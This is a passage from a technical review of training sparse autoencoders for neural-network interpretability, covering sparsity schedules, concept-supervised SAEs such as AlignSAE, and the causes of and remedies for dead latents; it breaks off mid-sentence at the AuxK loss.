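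Xiao and Zhang (2012), in *A Proximal-Gradient Homotopy Method for the Sparse Least-Squares Problem*, analysed a version that needs less computation. It multiplies $\lambda$ by a constant below 1 at each stage and starts from the previous stage's approximate solution. If the columns are sufficiently distinct and the final $\lambda$ is large enough, every intermediate code is sparse, so the problem behaves as though it involved only a few columns and is much better conditioned. The number of iterations needed for a precision of $\epsilon$ grows as $\log(1/\epsilon)$, compared with a bound of $1/\epsilon$ for the basic method without continuation. Going from a precision of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ would double the iterations instead of multiplying them by 1,000. *Continuation Path with Linear Convergence Rate* (2021) shows how to choose the successive values of $\lambda$ to keep the number of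 active entries at a desired level.

This order carries little risk when the dictionary is fixed, because the problem is convex and the path affects the speed but not the quality of the answer. An entry that is zero at a large $\lambda$ can become nonzero later, because its column is still in the dictionary and the algorithm checks it again at each stage.

Neither safeguard holds for an SAE. Its loss is not convex, and if a large initial $\lambda$ drives a ReLU latent to zero on every input, the latent stays at zero when $\lambda$ falls. An SAE that reaches the all-zero code therefore stays there, whereas continuation can start from that code without harm.

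### When the dictionary is also unknown

Heavy early sparsity can still work with an unknown dictionary if the method recomputes the codes directly. Blind source separation, for instance, recovers signals from recordings that mix them in unknown proportions, and the mixing matrix corresponds to the dictionary. *Robust Sparse Blind Source Separation* (2015) describes starting with a high threshold that keeps only the largest entries of each signal. These entries are least affected by noise and most likely to come from a single source, so they are the most useful for estimating the mixing matrix. The threshold then falls to include weaker entries, which, according to the paper, can also help the algorithm avoid local minima.

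*Sparse and Non-Negative BSS for Noisy Data* (2013) compares alternating least squares, which fits the signals and the mixing matrix in turn without a threshold, with a version whose threshold starts high and falls to zero. The final iterations of the two algorithms are identical, yet the version with the threshold separated the sources better. Here, early sparsity improved the final result even though the sparsity pressure was gone by the end.

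The result does not transfer directly to SAEs, because these methods can keep each source from disappearing. *Sparsity and adaptivity for the blind separation of partially correlated sources* (2014) gives every source its own threshold, which generally starts at the largest value in the first estimate of that source. As soon as the thresholds fall, each source has at least one entry that the algorithm can learn from. A single $\lambda$ shared by all the latents of an SAE does not guarantee this for each latent.

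Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, studied a network closer to an SAE, whose encoder refines its code over many iterations. With a constant $\lambda$, shrinkage biases the codes, and this bias carries over into the learned dictionary. Letting $\lambda$ decay across the iterations of each forward pass removes the bias from both. But their proof assumes that every column of the initial dictionary is already close to the true one. An ordinary SAE encoder doesn't iterate, and its dictionary usually starts random.

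### Combining the two orders

Tolooshams and Ba's condition shows when each order is useful. Early in training, the penalty can silence latents before they have learned a direction, which a ramp is meant to prevent. Once the directions are good, the penalty biases the activations. A ramp doesn't reduce this bias, because the shortfall of $\lambda/2$ depends on the final weight. A single schedule could address both problems by raising $\lambda$ from zero, holding it at full weight for most of the run, and then freezing the encoder and dropping the penalty. None of the experiments above tests whether the two benefits are additive.

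The middle stage is essential for a ReLU SAE. Wright and Sharkey began with sparse, trained latents, but L0 rose sharply once the encoder could train on reconstruction alone. There is therefore little reason to expect reconstruction alone to produce a sparse code from a random start. This weakens the claim that a reconstruction-only stage gives a ReLU dictionary its lasting structure, though such a stage may still keep latents alive until the penalty is added.

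SAEs that avoid shrinkage by design, such as TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, need a penalty-free final stage much less. They can still gain from a final stage trained on the language model's output, because this training corrects a mismatch between squared error and what the model uses. Sparsity schedules don't address that mismatch.

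## Adding concept supervision and independence losses after reconstruction

Sparsity schedules influence how many latents are active and how many survive, but not which concept a latent represents. To control that, some SAEs reserve latents for concepts chosen in advance and train them on labelled inputs. If this supervision is added late, the other latents usually already represent those concepts. The new losses may then move a concept into its reserved latent, or they may only train that latent to detect the concept while reconstruction still relies on the others.

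AlignSAE shows both outcomes, depending on which losses it uses. Yang and colleagues model its two stages on language model training, which starts with a broad unsupervised phase and then has a shorter phase that adapts the model to what people want from it.

### The questions and the slots

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people and questions about them, then froze it. Each question asks about one of six relations, such as a person's birth city, university or employer. The SAE takes the activation at the last token of the question, just before GPT-2 answers, and has one concept slot per relation plus 10,000 free latents. A second version, with 20 slots and 100,000 free latents, handles two-step questions, such as who the classmate of Barbara's mentor is.

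The data sets are small for dictionaries this wide. With two training phrasings per relation, 1,000 people yield at most 12,000 activation vectors for 10,006 latents. The two-step version trains on 4,000 questions with two labelled positions each, or about 8,000 vectors for 100,020 latents. Such a wide dictionary could come close to storing each input separately, a risk Gao and colleagues described for very wide SAEs. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the free latents correspond to real features.

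### Five losses and their weights

Let $s_r$ be the activation of the slot for relation $r$, and let $f_j$ be the activation of free latent $j$. The appendix defines the losses as follows.

| Loss | Definition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 / 768$ | 1.0 |
| Sparsity | mean of $\lvert f_j \rvert$ over the free latents | 0.001 |
| Binding | $-\log p_r$ for the correct relation, where $p$ is the softmax over the slots | 1.0 |
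| Orthogonality | $\sum_r \sum_j \text{cov}(s_r, f_j)^2$ | 0.01 |
| Value | $-\log$ of the probability that a small network, given only $s_r$, assigns to the answer's first token | 0.5 |

The binding loss compares the slots only with each other. If the correct slot has activation $a$ and the other five are at zero, its share is $e^a/(e^a + 5)$, so $a$ must reach about 6.2 for a share of 99%.

The value loss is meant to make a slot carry evidence about the answer as well as the type of question. This is hard to do with one number, since the employer slot would have to distinguish up to 327 companies. In a run with both stages, the value loss ended at 3.41, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct token. That result doesn't support Yang and colleagues' description of the loss as a guarantee that each slot predicts the actual answer.

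The sparsity penalty is very weak. Multiplying the reconstruction and sparsity terms by 768 gives the usual $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$ with $\lambda \approx 0.00008$, compared with about 1 in Wright and Sharkey's SAEs. The activations may differ in scale, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. The paper's two accounts of stage one, with and without the sparsity penalty, may therefore describe nearly the same training. Still, Yang and colleagues report that weights above 0.01 caused too many dead latents in preliminary runs, so the penalty may affect training more than this estimate suggests.

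### Two stages, or perhaps three

Stage one runs for 100 epochs and stage two for 500, both at the same learning rate. With 12,000 training questions and 64 inputs per step, that is about 19,000 steps for stage one and 94,000 for stage two. According to the appendix, every loss is active throughout stage two, but the main text describes strengthening the binding and value losses first and activating the orthogonality penalty afterwards, which would add a third stage.

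The status of one further loss is also unclear. The appendix defines an independence score for the free latents, the sum of their squared covariances with each other, and states that training does not optimise it. The same appendix mentions six jointly optimised losses, although its formula contains five. The published numbers make this more than a slip of the pen. For the SAE with both stages, the five weighted losses add up to

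$$0.0256 + 0.00002 + 0.0762 + 0.0038 + 1.7063 \approx 1.8118,$$

but the reported total is 1.8594. The missing 0.0476 is exactly 0.01 times the independence score of 4.7621, and the total for the run without stage one works out in the same way.

The reported total therefore includes the score at a weight of 0.01. The code may have only added it to the log and never used its gradient. If the gradient was used, AlignSAE also delayed an independence loss among its free latents. A low score would then be the result of training to reduce it, so it would not show that the free latents had become less redundant without such a loss.

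### What the finished SAE can do

Yang and colleagues use two main tests. The first, diagonal accuracy, is the share of questions for which the correct slot is the most active one, averaged over the relations. Chance is 1/6. In the second, the swap test, they multiply a different slot's decoder column by a strength $\alpha$ and add it to the activation. A swap succeeds if GPT-2 then outputs the answer to that slot's question about the same person. For example, when they amplified the university slot during a question about a birth date, GPT-2 output the person's university.

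| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal accuracy, test questions | 0.238 | 1.000 |
| Diagonal accuracy, unseen phrasings | 0.165 | 0.912 |
| Swap success | 0.040 | 0.847 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0000653 | 0.0742 |

The same losses and schedule work at layer 6 but fail at layer 0. Labels can only bind a slot to information the frozen network has already computed by that layer, and at layer 0 the last token's activation apparently doesn't yet contain the relation in usable form.

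Yang and colleagues attribute the higher reconstruction error in the middle layers to the slots. But the activations may also be larger there, and raw error grows with their scale. A comparison with an unsupervised SAE on the same layer would separate the effect of the slots from the effect of scale.

Swaps work only in a narrow range of strengths. At layer 6 the success rate was 54% at $\alpha = 1$, 85% at $\alpha = 2$ and 23% at $\alpha = 10$. Three quarters of the failures at $\alpha = 2$ were still answers of the right type, such as the wrong city. The abstract gives 94.8% for the same task, which does not match the tables. The paper also describes the intervention inconsistently. In the main text, the new column is added to the activation, but in one passage of the appendix the original slot is set to zero and the whole reconstruction is passed to GPT-2, so reconstruction errors would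 also affect the answers.

An unsupervised SAE spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents, while AlignSAE used about one. This comparison overstates the difference, because the count for AlignSAE includes only its concept slots and so could not have exceeded six.

Good binding was also easier to achieve than control. On two-step questions, diagonal accuracy was 100%, but swap success peaked at 7.86%, compared with at most 2.7% for an unsupervised SAE. A linear classifier also identified these relations almost perfectly from the same activations. With 91 relations from a public knowledge base, the correct slot was the most active for 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of unfamiliar ones, against a chance level of 1.1%. The results for this larger set cover binding and reconstruction but not swaps.

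### Why a slot can recognise a relation without controlling it

Yang and colleagues removed the three supervised-stage losses one at a time. The table gives swap success at the best strength for each version.

| Version | Diagonal accuracy, unseen phrasings | Swap success | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No binding loss | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| No orthogonality penalty | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
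| No value loss | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

Without the orthogonality penalty, the slots still identify most relations but no longer control the answer. This is because diagonal accuracy, which measures identification, depends on the encoder, while the swaps that test control depend on the decoder column, which the binding loss does not affect.

Suppose $y$ is 1 when a question asks for a birth city and 0 otherwise, and GPT-2 represents this by adding $y\,r$ to its activation, where $r$ is some direction. During stage one, a free latent learns to output $y$, with the decoder column $r$. In stage two, the binding loss trains the slot to output $y$ as well. If $v$ is the slot's decoder column and $u$ is the free latent's, their joint contribution is

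$$y\,v + y\,u = y\,(v + u).$$

The reconstruction is perfect whenever $v + u = r$. This already holds with $u = r$ and $v = 0$, so the gradient for $v$ is zero. The slot then detects every question about a birth city, but adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes nothing.

The orthogonality penalty raises the loss when the free latent duplicates the slot. Once the free latent stops carrying $y$, the reconstruction lacks $y\,r$, and training to reduce the resulting error moves $v$ towards $r$. Until that happens, the slot's column contains nothing that later layers of GPT-2 can use. This fits Yang and colleagues' interpretation that information about the relations leaks into the free latents when the penalty is missing.

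The example also suggests that staging makes the problem worse. If the slot and the free latent both output $y$ from the start and both columns begin at zero, they receive the same gradient and end at $r/2$ each, so the slot keeps half of the effect. A reconstruction-only stage lets the free latent take all of $r$ before the slot is connected to the relation. The orthogonality penalty may therefore be correcting a problem that the schedule causes. Testing this would require swap results without the first stage, with and without the penalty, but the published results for the run without that stage do not include swaps.

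The result without the value loss is harder to explain. Accuracy fell to chance, and it was only 0.177 on the training questions. Yet the binding loss was still active, and it is an ordinary classification loss on data that a linear classifier should separate easily. The swap success of 0.72 also means most decoder columns pointed in useful directions. The table gives single values with no spread across runs, so this may be one failed run, and it is weak evidence that binding needs the value loss.

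### What a covariance penalty measures

Squared covariance is an imperfect measure of dependence, partly because it depends on scale. This creates the same loophole as in an L1 penalty. If a free latent's activations become ten times smaller and its decoder column ten times longer, it still duplicates the slot, but the penalty falls by a factor of 100. The main text of the AlignSAE paper uses correlation instead, which removes this loophole.

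It also detects only linear dependence. Suppose a slot takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a free latent is 1 when the slot is 0 or 2, and 0 when the slot is 1. The slot's value determines the free latent's, but their covariance is zero.

The third reason is noise. In a batch of 64 inputs, two unrelated latents with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ still have a squared sample covariance of about $\sigma_r^2 \sigma_j^2 / 64$ on average. Summed over all pairs, this adds

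$$\frac{1}{64}\Big(\sum_r \sigma_r^2\Big)\Big(\sum_j \sigma_j^2\Big)$$

to the penalty, which training can lower by making *any* free latent less active, whether or not it duplicates a slot. If each slot has an activation of 6.2 on a sixth of the questions, the slot variances add up to about 32. A free latent that has an activation of 1 on 1% of inputs then adds about 0.00005 to the weighted loss through this term, and only about a billionth through the L1 penalty.

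The published formulas therefore imply that the orthogonality penalty would supply most of the sparsity pressure in stage two, and that it could silence free latents unrelated to the labelled relations. Yang and colleagues' published results don't test this calculation, because none of their tables counts dead latents and they give no sparsity figure for the run without the penalty.

### Ramping the labels in

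A hard switch exposes a finished dictionary to the full label losses at once. *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* avoids this by raising them linearly after the unsupervised warm-up. Write the inputs as the columns of a matrix $Y$, their sparse codes as $G$ and the dictionary as $D$. Leaving out the terms that keep the matrices small, the method minimises

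$$\tfrac12\lVert Y - DG\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac{\alpha_t}{2}\lVert AG - Q\rVert_F^2 + \tfrac{\beta_t}{2}\lVert WG - H\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. Each class owns an equal share of the dictionary. $Q$ marks the entries that belong to an input's class, $H$ contains the class labels, and $A$ and $W$ are linear maps from the codes to these two targets. The ramp acts on the weights $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$, which rise together.

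The labels reach the dictionary only indirectly. The update for $D$ minimises reconstruction error alone, but it uses codes that the labels have already influenced. The map $A$ does not learn slowly from random weights, as a classifier trained by gradient descent would. The method solves for it exactly at each iteration:

$$A = QG^\top\Big(GG^\top + \frac{\mu}{\alpha_t} I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The constant $\mu$ keeps $A$ small, and the effect of $\mu$ is three times as strong when $\alpha_t$ is a third of its final value. The ramp therefore weakens the label term in two ways, by lowering its weight and by making $A$ smaller.

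An exact solution removes one source of early noise but leaves a feedback loop, in which $A$ fits the current codes to the labels and the next update moves the codes towards what $A$ predicts. The paper argues that this loop could make the codes collapse onto the training labels. A classifier that relied on such codes would do badly on new inputs, which have no labels to guide their codes.

The paper does report a related problem. Its convex encoder, which computes each code by solving an L1 problem, could overfit the training data when it also used the labels, so the experiments left the labels out of that encoder. This supports the worry about supervision, but it doesn't show that a delay fixes the problem, and the paper has no run without the delay to test that. The convergence proof assumes constant weights and shows only that training approaches some critical point, not that a ramp leads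 to a better one.

### Freezing the dictionary before the labels arrive

*SPG* trains a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents and $k = 32$ for 50 epochs on features from an image model, then freezes it, which rules out collapse. The second stage learns only two lists of 4,096 non-negative coefficients, one for normal image regions and one for defects. Multiplying each list by the dictionary gives a guide vector, and the method classifies a region by which guide vector it resembles more. An L1 penalty keeps both lists sparse, so a user can see which dictionary entries contribute to a decision.

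This keeps reconstruction error, L0 and the number of dead latents exactly as they were before the labels were added, which no version of AlignSAE can guarantee. But the second stage can only use the labels to select and combine existing directions. If the dictionary has split a kind of defect across many latents, the guide has to include them all. The second stage also can't add a kind of defect that the dictionary has missed.

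On images of product types absent from training, *SPG* separated defective from normal pixels with an AUROC of 92.3% on one benchmark and 96.0% on another, the best among the methods compared. (AUROC is the probability that a random defective pixel gets a higher score than a random normal one.) A frozen dictionary can therefore be good enough for a practical task. The paper's ablations vary the width, the sparsity, the image model and the scoring rule, but they keep the SAE frozen, so they do not show how unfreezing it would change the results.

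### Concepts first, free latents last

A different way to stop free latents from duplicating the slots is to train them last. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, do this for image classifiers. For the first 30 epochs, they train an encoder to predict whether each labelled concept is in the image and where. They then freeze this encoder and spend 50 epochs training a decoder that rebuilds the classifier's activation $h$ from the predictions. In the last 30 epochs, 36 free latents learn to supply the rest, with the loss

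$$\lVert \hat{h}_{free} + \hat{h}_{concept} - h\rVert_2^2 + \lVert z_{free}\rVert_1 .$$

In the birth-city example, the concept part would already contribute $y\,r$ when the free latents start to learn. Copying $y$ would then raise the L1 penalty without reducing the error, so the order of training serves the same purpose as the orthogonality penalty. This works only to the extent that the concept part recovers $r$. If it recovers 80% of $r$, the free latents can still reduce the error by learning the remaining 20%, and they then carry information about the concept.

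Ding and colleagues argue that their staging prevents such leakage. In one test, they trained the concept part only on facial concepts and divided its reconstruction error on the background by its error on the face. The ratio was 1.40 to 1.47 in three layers, compared with 0.98 to 1.02 for an earlier method, so the concept part does concentrate on faces. But the earlier method was trained without labels for where a concept appears, so the test can't separate the effect of the training order from that of the extra labels.

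### Delaying only the independence loss

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses concept labels from the start and delays only the losses that shape what the concepts do. Its model, CCW-Net, which is not an SAE, attaches a layer of concept vectors and a new output stage to a frozen network, such as one that steers an aircraft pursuing another.

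Training has three phases. The first uses the task and the concept labels. The second freezes the concept encoder and trains a separate model to learn what each concept's vector looks like when the concept is present and when it is absent. The third adds the causal losses. One of them replaces an absent concept's vector with the one it would have if present, and penalises any change in the output. The separate model supplies the replacement vector, which it can learn only from an encoder that already represents the concept. This is a more concrete reason to delay the causal losses than the claim that early gradients are noisy.

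Independence here means that the concepts' effects on the output add up. If $\Delta$ is the change from switching all concepts on and $\Delta_j$ the change from switching on concept $j$ alone, the loss is

$$\Big\lVert \Delta - \sum_j \Delta_j \Big\rVert^2 .$$

An SAE's reconstruction always satisfies this condition because its decoder is linear. The loss would affect an SAE only if one measured the effects in the language model's output.

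On the aircraft task, 94.5% of the effect on the output came through concepts that were present, compared with 88.1% without the causal losses. On a driving task, the figures were 89.8% and 87.5%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. In a separate ablation on the aircraft task, removing only the independence loss lowered the share from 97.3% to 94.8%. These comparisons test whether the losses help, but they don't test whether it is better to add them late.

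Rountree and colleagues found the same gap between recognition and control as in AlignSAE. An earlier concept layer identified the aircraft concepts with at least 91% accuracy, but the concepts that were present accounted for only 50% of the effect. An even spread over all four concepts would also give 50%, because two of the four are present at any time.

### Labels from the first step

Other researchers use concept labels from the beginning of training. Härle and colleagues developed G-SAE in 2025, at the same time as AlignSAE. Yang and colleagues describe G-SAE as conditioning an SAE's latents on labelled concepts so that each concept ends up in a single latent, and they regard it as independent support for supervising SAEs. They claim an advantage for AlignSAE because it was evaluated with swap tests and two-step questions, but this difference in evaluation does not show that its two-stage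 schedule is better.

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) removes the encoder. It fixes in advance which concepts each input contains and learns the vectors for those concepts together with a decoder. Because the labels determine the sparse structure, the method needs no L1 penalty and has no sparsity weight to ramp. The drawback is that someone must name the concepts beforehand, while an ordinary SAE can find features that nobody has labelled.

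The most explicit argument against adding constraints late comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They hold that such constraints work best while a model's representations are forming, because later fine-tuning has to restructure what is already there. They train a language model, Steerling-8B, and not an SAE on a frozen one. Before the model predicts a token, it splits its hidden state $h$ into three parts,

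$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum for unlabelled ones, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Dropout randomly removes $\varepsilon$ during training, so that the model learns not to rely on it.

Training adds three losses to the usual language-modelling loss. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the labels for a passage. The reconstruction loss trains $\hat{u}$ to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the correct labelled concepts. The independence loss penalises covariance between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, but its gradient changes only the unlabelled part, so the labelled concepts have priority where the two overlap. Concept-SAE gives them the same priority through the order of training, whereas AlignSAE's formula lets the penalty change the slots as well.

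The combined objective gives each loss a constant weight, but the model relies more on its own concept predictions as training proceeds. Madsen and colleagues also consider these predictions unreliable early in training, so at first they always replace $\hat{k}$ with the value computed from the true labels, $\hat{k}^{*}$, and $\hat{u}$ with its ideal value, $h - \hat{k}^{*}$. They then lower the probability of each replacement to a constant value.

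At the start, the two replaced parts add up to

$$\hat{k}^{*} + (h - \hat{k}^{*}) = h,$$

so the output layer receives the ordinary hidden state even when dropout removes $\varepsilon$. It has to cope with imperfect concept predictions only as the replacements become rarer. Steerling's concept losses are thus present from the first step, but the bottleneck itself comes in gradually. The designers shared the worry behind staged training and dealt with it without withholding the labels.

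Their experiments show that the approach is workable at scale. Across a thousandfold range of training compute, the concept module had a small downside that did not grow with scale, and the labelled and unlabelled parts became less dependent on each other as compute increased. These runs compare models with and without the module, but they do not test whether adding it late is better than adding it early.

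The claim also applies only partly to SAEs. Steerling's hidden states can adapt to the concept losses, but GPT-2's activations stay the same however AlignSAE schedules its labels. Only the SAE's dictionary is still being learned. The argument has some force there, because a free latent that has come to represent a relation during stage one is the kind of existing structure that a later loss has to undo.

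## Why latents die, and which remedies compete with staging

Fitting reconstruction first keeps latents alive only if an early loss would otherwise have killed them. Latents also die because of competition under TopK, poor initialisation, the optimiser, and the distribution of the activations. Changing the order of the losses does little about most of these causes, while several remedies that take little compute address them directly.

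### Deaths during training

An L1 penalty can kill latents even when all of them start alive. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, starting with no dead latents. At the highest of four penalty weights, about 80% of the latents died during training. Ramping up the penalty gradually could save some of these, but not latents whose features are too weak to survive the final penalty.

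Under TopK, a latent dies when others outrank it on every input. Makhzani and Frey saw this happen at small $k$. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* compares SAEs with $k$ from 16 to 256, all trained with an extra loss for dead latents. The smaller $k$ was, the more data the SAEs needed before 90% of their latents were in use, and some of the sparsest never used all of them. Starting with a larger $k$ could help. However, Simon and colleagues note, without giving figures, that lowering $k$ during training can also kill latents that started alive.

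Poor initialisation is a third cause of dead latents. The gradient of the squared error with respect to an active latent's value is $-2\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$, so training raises the value if the decoder column $d_i$ points towards the remaining error and lowers it if it points away. If the encoder row and the decoder column start as independent random directions, the column initially points away from the error on about half of the inputs that activate the latent.

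Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder makes each latent's encoder and decoder directions parallel. While the SAE still explains little of the input, nearly every input that activates a latent then also strengthens it. Ramping up sparsity gradually would give a poorly initialized latent more time to align its directions, but the transposed initialization removes the misalignment without extra training. Gao and colleagues impose it only at the first step and let the directions separate afterwards. In their ablations on GPT-2, it also substantially reduced reconstruction error. With this initialization, their auxiliary loss for dead latents, or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell.

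The optimiser can also kill latents. In Anthropic's 2023 work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the number of dead latents depended on the learning rate, batch size, data repetition and training length. Adam adds another risk because it keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients. Simon and colleagues describe how these averages become outdated while a latent is inactive, so a brief activation can cause an oversized update that silences the latent again. A lower learning rate or a modified optimiser addresses this problem more directly than a delayed penalty.

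### Latents that are dead before the first step

Simon and colleagues asked why identical TopK SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to activation outliers, which have their effect before training begins. These are dimensions whose average value is large compared with how much they vary between inputs.

Let $\mu$ be the average activation and $w_i$ the encoder row of latent $i$. With all biases at zero, the latent's value before the activation rule is

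$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

The term $w_i\cdot\mu$ shifts the value by the same amount on every input, so only the other term depends on the input's content. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of $-0.01$ on the first dimension is shifted by about $-10$ and is almost never positive. A latent with a weight of $+0.01$ is shifted by about $+10$ and is positive on practically every input. Only latents with a weight near zero on that dimension are positive on some inputs and not on others.

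Under ReLU, a large negative shift makes a latent dead. Under TopK, even a latent with a moderate positive shift can be dead, because latents with larger shifts take all $k$ places on every input. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the outliers as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. They derive the share of latents that are dead at initialisation:

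$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The constant $C$ is roughly the largest fluctuation, in standard deviations, expected in the test sample. It is 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. The constant $t_k$ reflects how few latents TopK selects, and equals 2.42 for 64 out of 8,192. At $\gamma = 1$, the ReLU formula gives one dead latent in 100,000. At $\gamma = 15$, it gives 39% dead latents, and the TopK formula gives 98%. The share of dead latents under ReLU cannot exceed 50%, because half of all random directions have a positive shift.

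Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. They counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive on 100,000 held-out inputs. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths. The autoencoders for AlphaFold3 and one layer of the protein model ESM3, both with $\gamma \approx 15$, started with about 98% of their latents dead, as the formula predicts.

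The ReLU formula overestimates deaths in some layers, where occasional inputs lie much further from the average than a normal distribution would predict. When the researchers set $\gamma$ directly in synthetic data, deaths rose steadily with it, which is evidence that higher $\gamma$ causes deaths. The language models in the study have at most about 400 million parameters, so the results don't show how severe the problem is in much larger models.

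### Why delaying the penalty may not revive them

A latent that is inactive on every input gets no gradient for its own weights, whether $\lambda$ is 5 or 0, so something else in the SAE must change before the latent can activate.

In Simon and colleagues' SAEs, the encoder subtracts a shared bias $b$ from the input and the decoder adds it back, so the shift disappears as $b$ approaches $\mu$. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, latents with positive values that were too small for TopK to select revived within about 200,000 steps, even with $b$ frozen. Latents whose values were always negative revived much more slowly, and only if $b$ was trainable. At $\gamma \ge 30$, between 75% and 90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

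The bias $b$ learns slowly because its updates do not grow with the size of the activations. AlphaFold3's average activation has a length of about 80,000 over 384 dimensions, so at least one dimension has an average above 4,000 in absolute value. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, the highest in the study, Adam would move each entry of $b$ by about 100 in 100,000 steps. In the trained SAE, $b$ captured less than 0.3% of the average after 100,000 steps. Active latents also learn to reconstruct the average, which removes much of the error that would otherwise push $b$ towards it.

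In an SAE without a shared bias on the encoder's input, dead latents cannot recover even this slowly. If the encoder computes only $W_{enc}x + b_{enc}$, a latent with a negative value on every input gets zero gradient and stays dead however long a reconstruction-only stage lasts, unless an additional loss or a restart revives it. This is an inference from the gradient, since Simon and colleagues do not compare runs with and without a delayed penalty.

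The problem could affect AlignSAE, even though GPT-2 has weak outliers on ordinary text. AlignSAE trains only on activations from the last token of questions with a few fixed phrasings, and these activations probably share a large common component. The real value of $\gamma$ for its 12,000 training vectors is unknown, but if it were 5, the ReLU formula would predict about 23% dead latents before the first stage began.

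### Centring the activations

Simon and colleagues remove the shift before the first training step by starting $b$ at the centre of the activations. The table gives the share of latents that never reach the top $k$ at initialisation, using the layer of each model with the most dead latents after centring. Whitening centres the activations and also rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction.

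| Model and layer | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 32.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT (text), layer 5 | 67.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (images), layer 1 | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| ESM3 (proteins), layer 1 | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| AlphaFold3 (proteins) | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Evo1 (genomes), layer 14 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |

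Evo1's problem is instead that four of its 4,096 principal directions account for 99% of the variance, so TopK selects latents aligned with those directions on almost every input. About 58% of its latents were still dead after training with centring. Whitening removes the imbalance in variance, but it also makes the reconstruction loss weight originally low-variance directions as heavily as high-variance ones.

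The choice of centre also affects how many latents die. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, subtracting the arithmetic mean raised the share of dead latents from 57.6% to 91.7%, because a few extreme inputs had pulled the mean away from typical activations. Starting at the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, reduced the share to zero.

Simon and colleagues mainly used TopK SAEs but also tested ReLU and JumpReLU. For JumpReLU, centring reduced dead latents after training from 62.8% to zero on the image model DINOv2-L and from 67.7% to zero on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The centred JumpReLU SAEs on Evo1 and AlphaFold3 also had no dead latents, but their L0 was above 640, against a target of 64. For ReLU, centring helped when the sparsity penalty was low, but latents still died when it was high. Centring could complement a penalty ramp, since the two address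 different causes of dead latents.

Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. A poorly centred shared bias probably does not explain these deaths, because the team normally starts the bias at the geometric median, as Anthropic did in 2023. This assumes that their ablations kept that setting.

### Restarting dead latents

Resampling gives a dead latent a new direction. The procedure in the Transformer Circuits Thread has six steps:

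1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have been inactive for the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale this input to length one and use it as the latent's decoder column.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, with one fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set the latent's encoder bias to zero.
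6. Reset the optimiser's running averages for the weights that changed.

With 8,192 activation vectors per step, a latent must be inactive on about 102 million vectors to count as dead. All four resamplings take place in the first tenth of the 1-million-step run.

Resampling can work even when the sparsity penalty is already at full weight. In the earlier calculation with $\lambda = 5$ and 80% of the variance explained, a latent needed a dot product above 2.5 with the remaining error $r$, which a random direction almost never reached. A resampled latent points towards a real input $x$. If $r$ is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as in a least-squares fit, the dot product is

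$$\frac{r\cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert} = \frac{\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert} \approx 5.5,$$

so the latent is worth using on that input immediately. Resampling can therefore still help after a ramp has ended.

Anthropic's researchers found that this resampling procedure worked better than random re-initialisation or no resampling. It still caused sudden rises in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

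### Giving dead latents a gradient

Gao and colleagues instead use AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE has missed. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the remaining error. AuxK selects the $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the largest values, usually 512, and uses them to form a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

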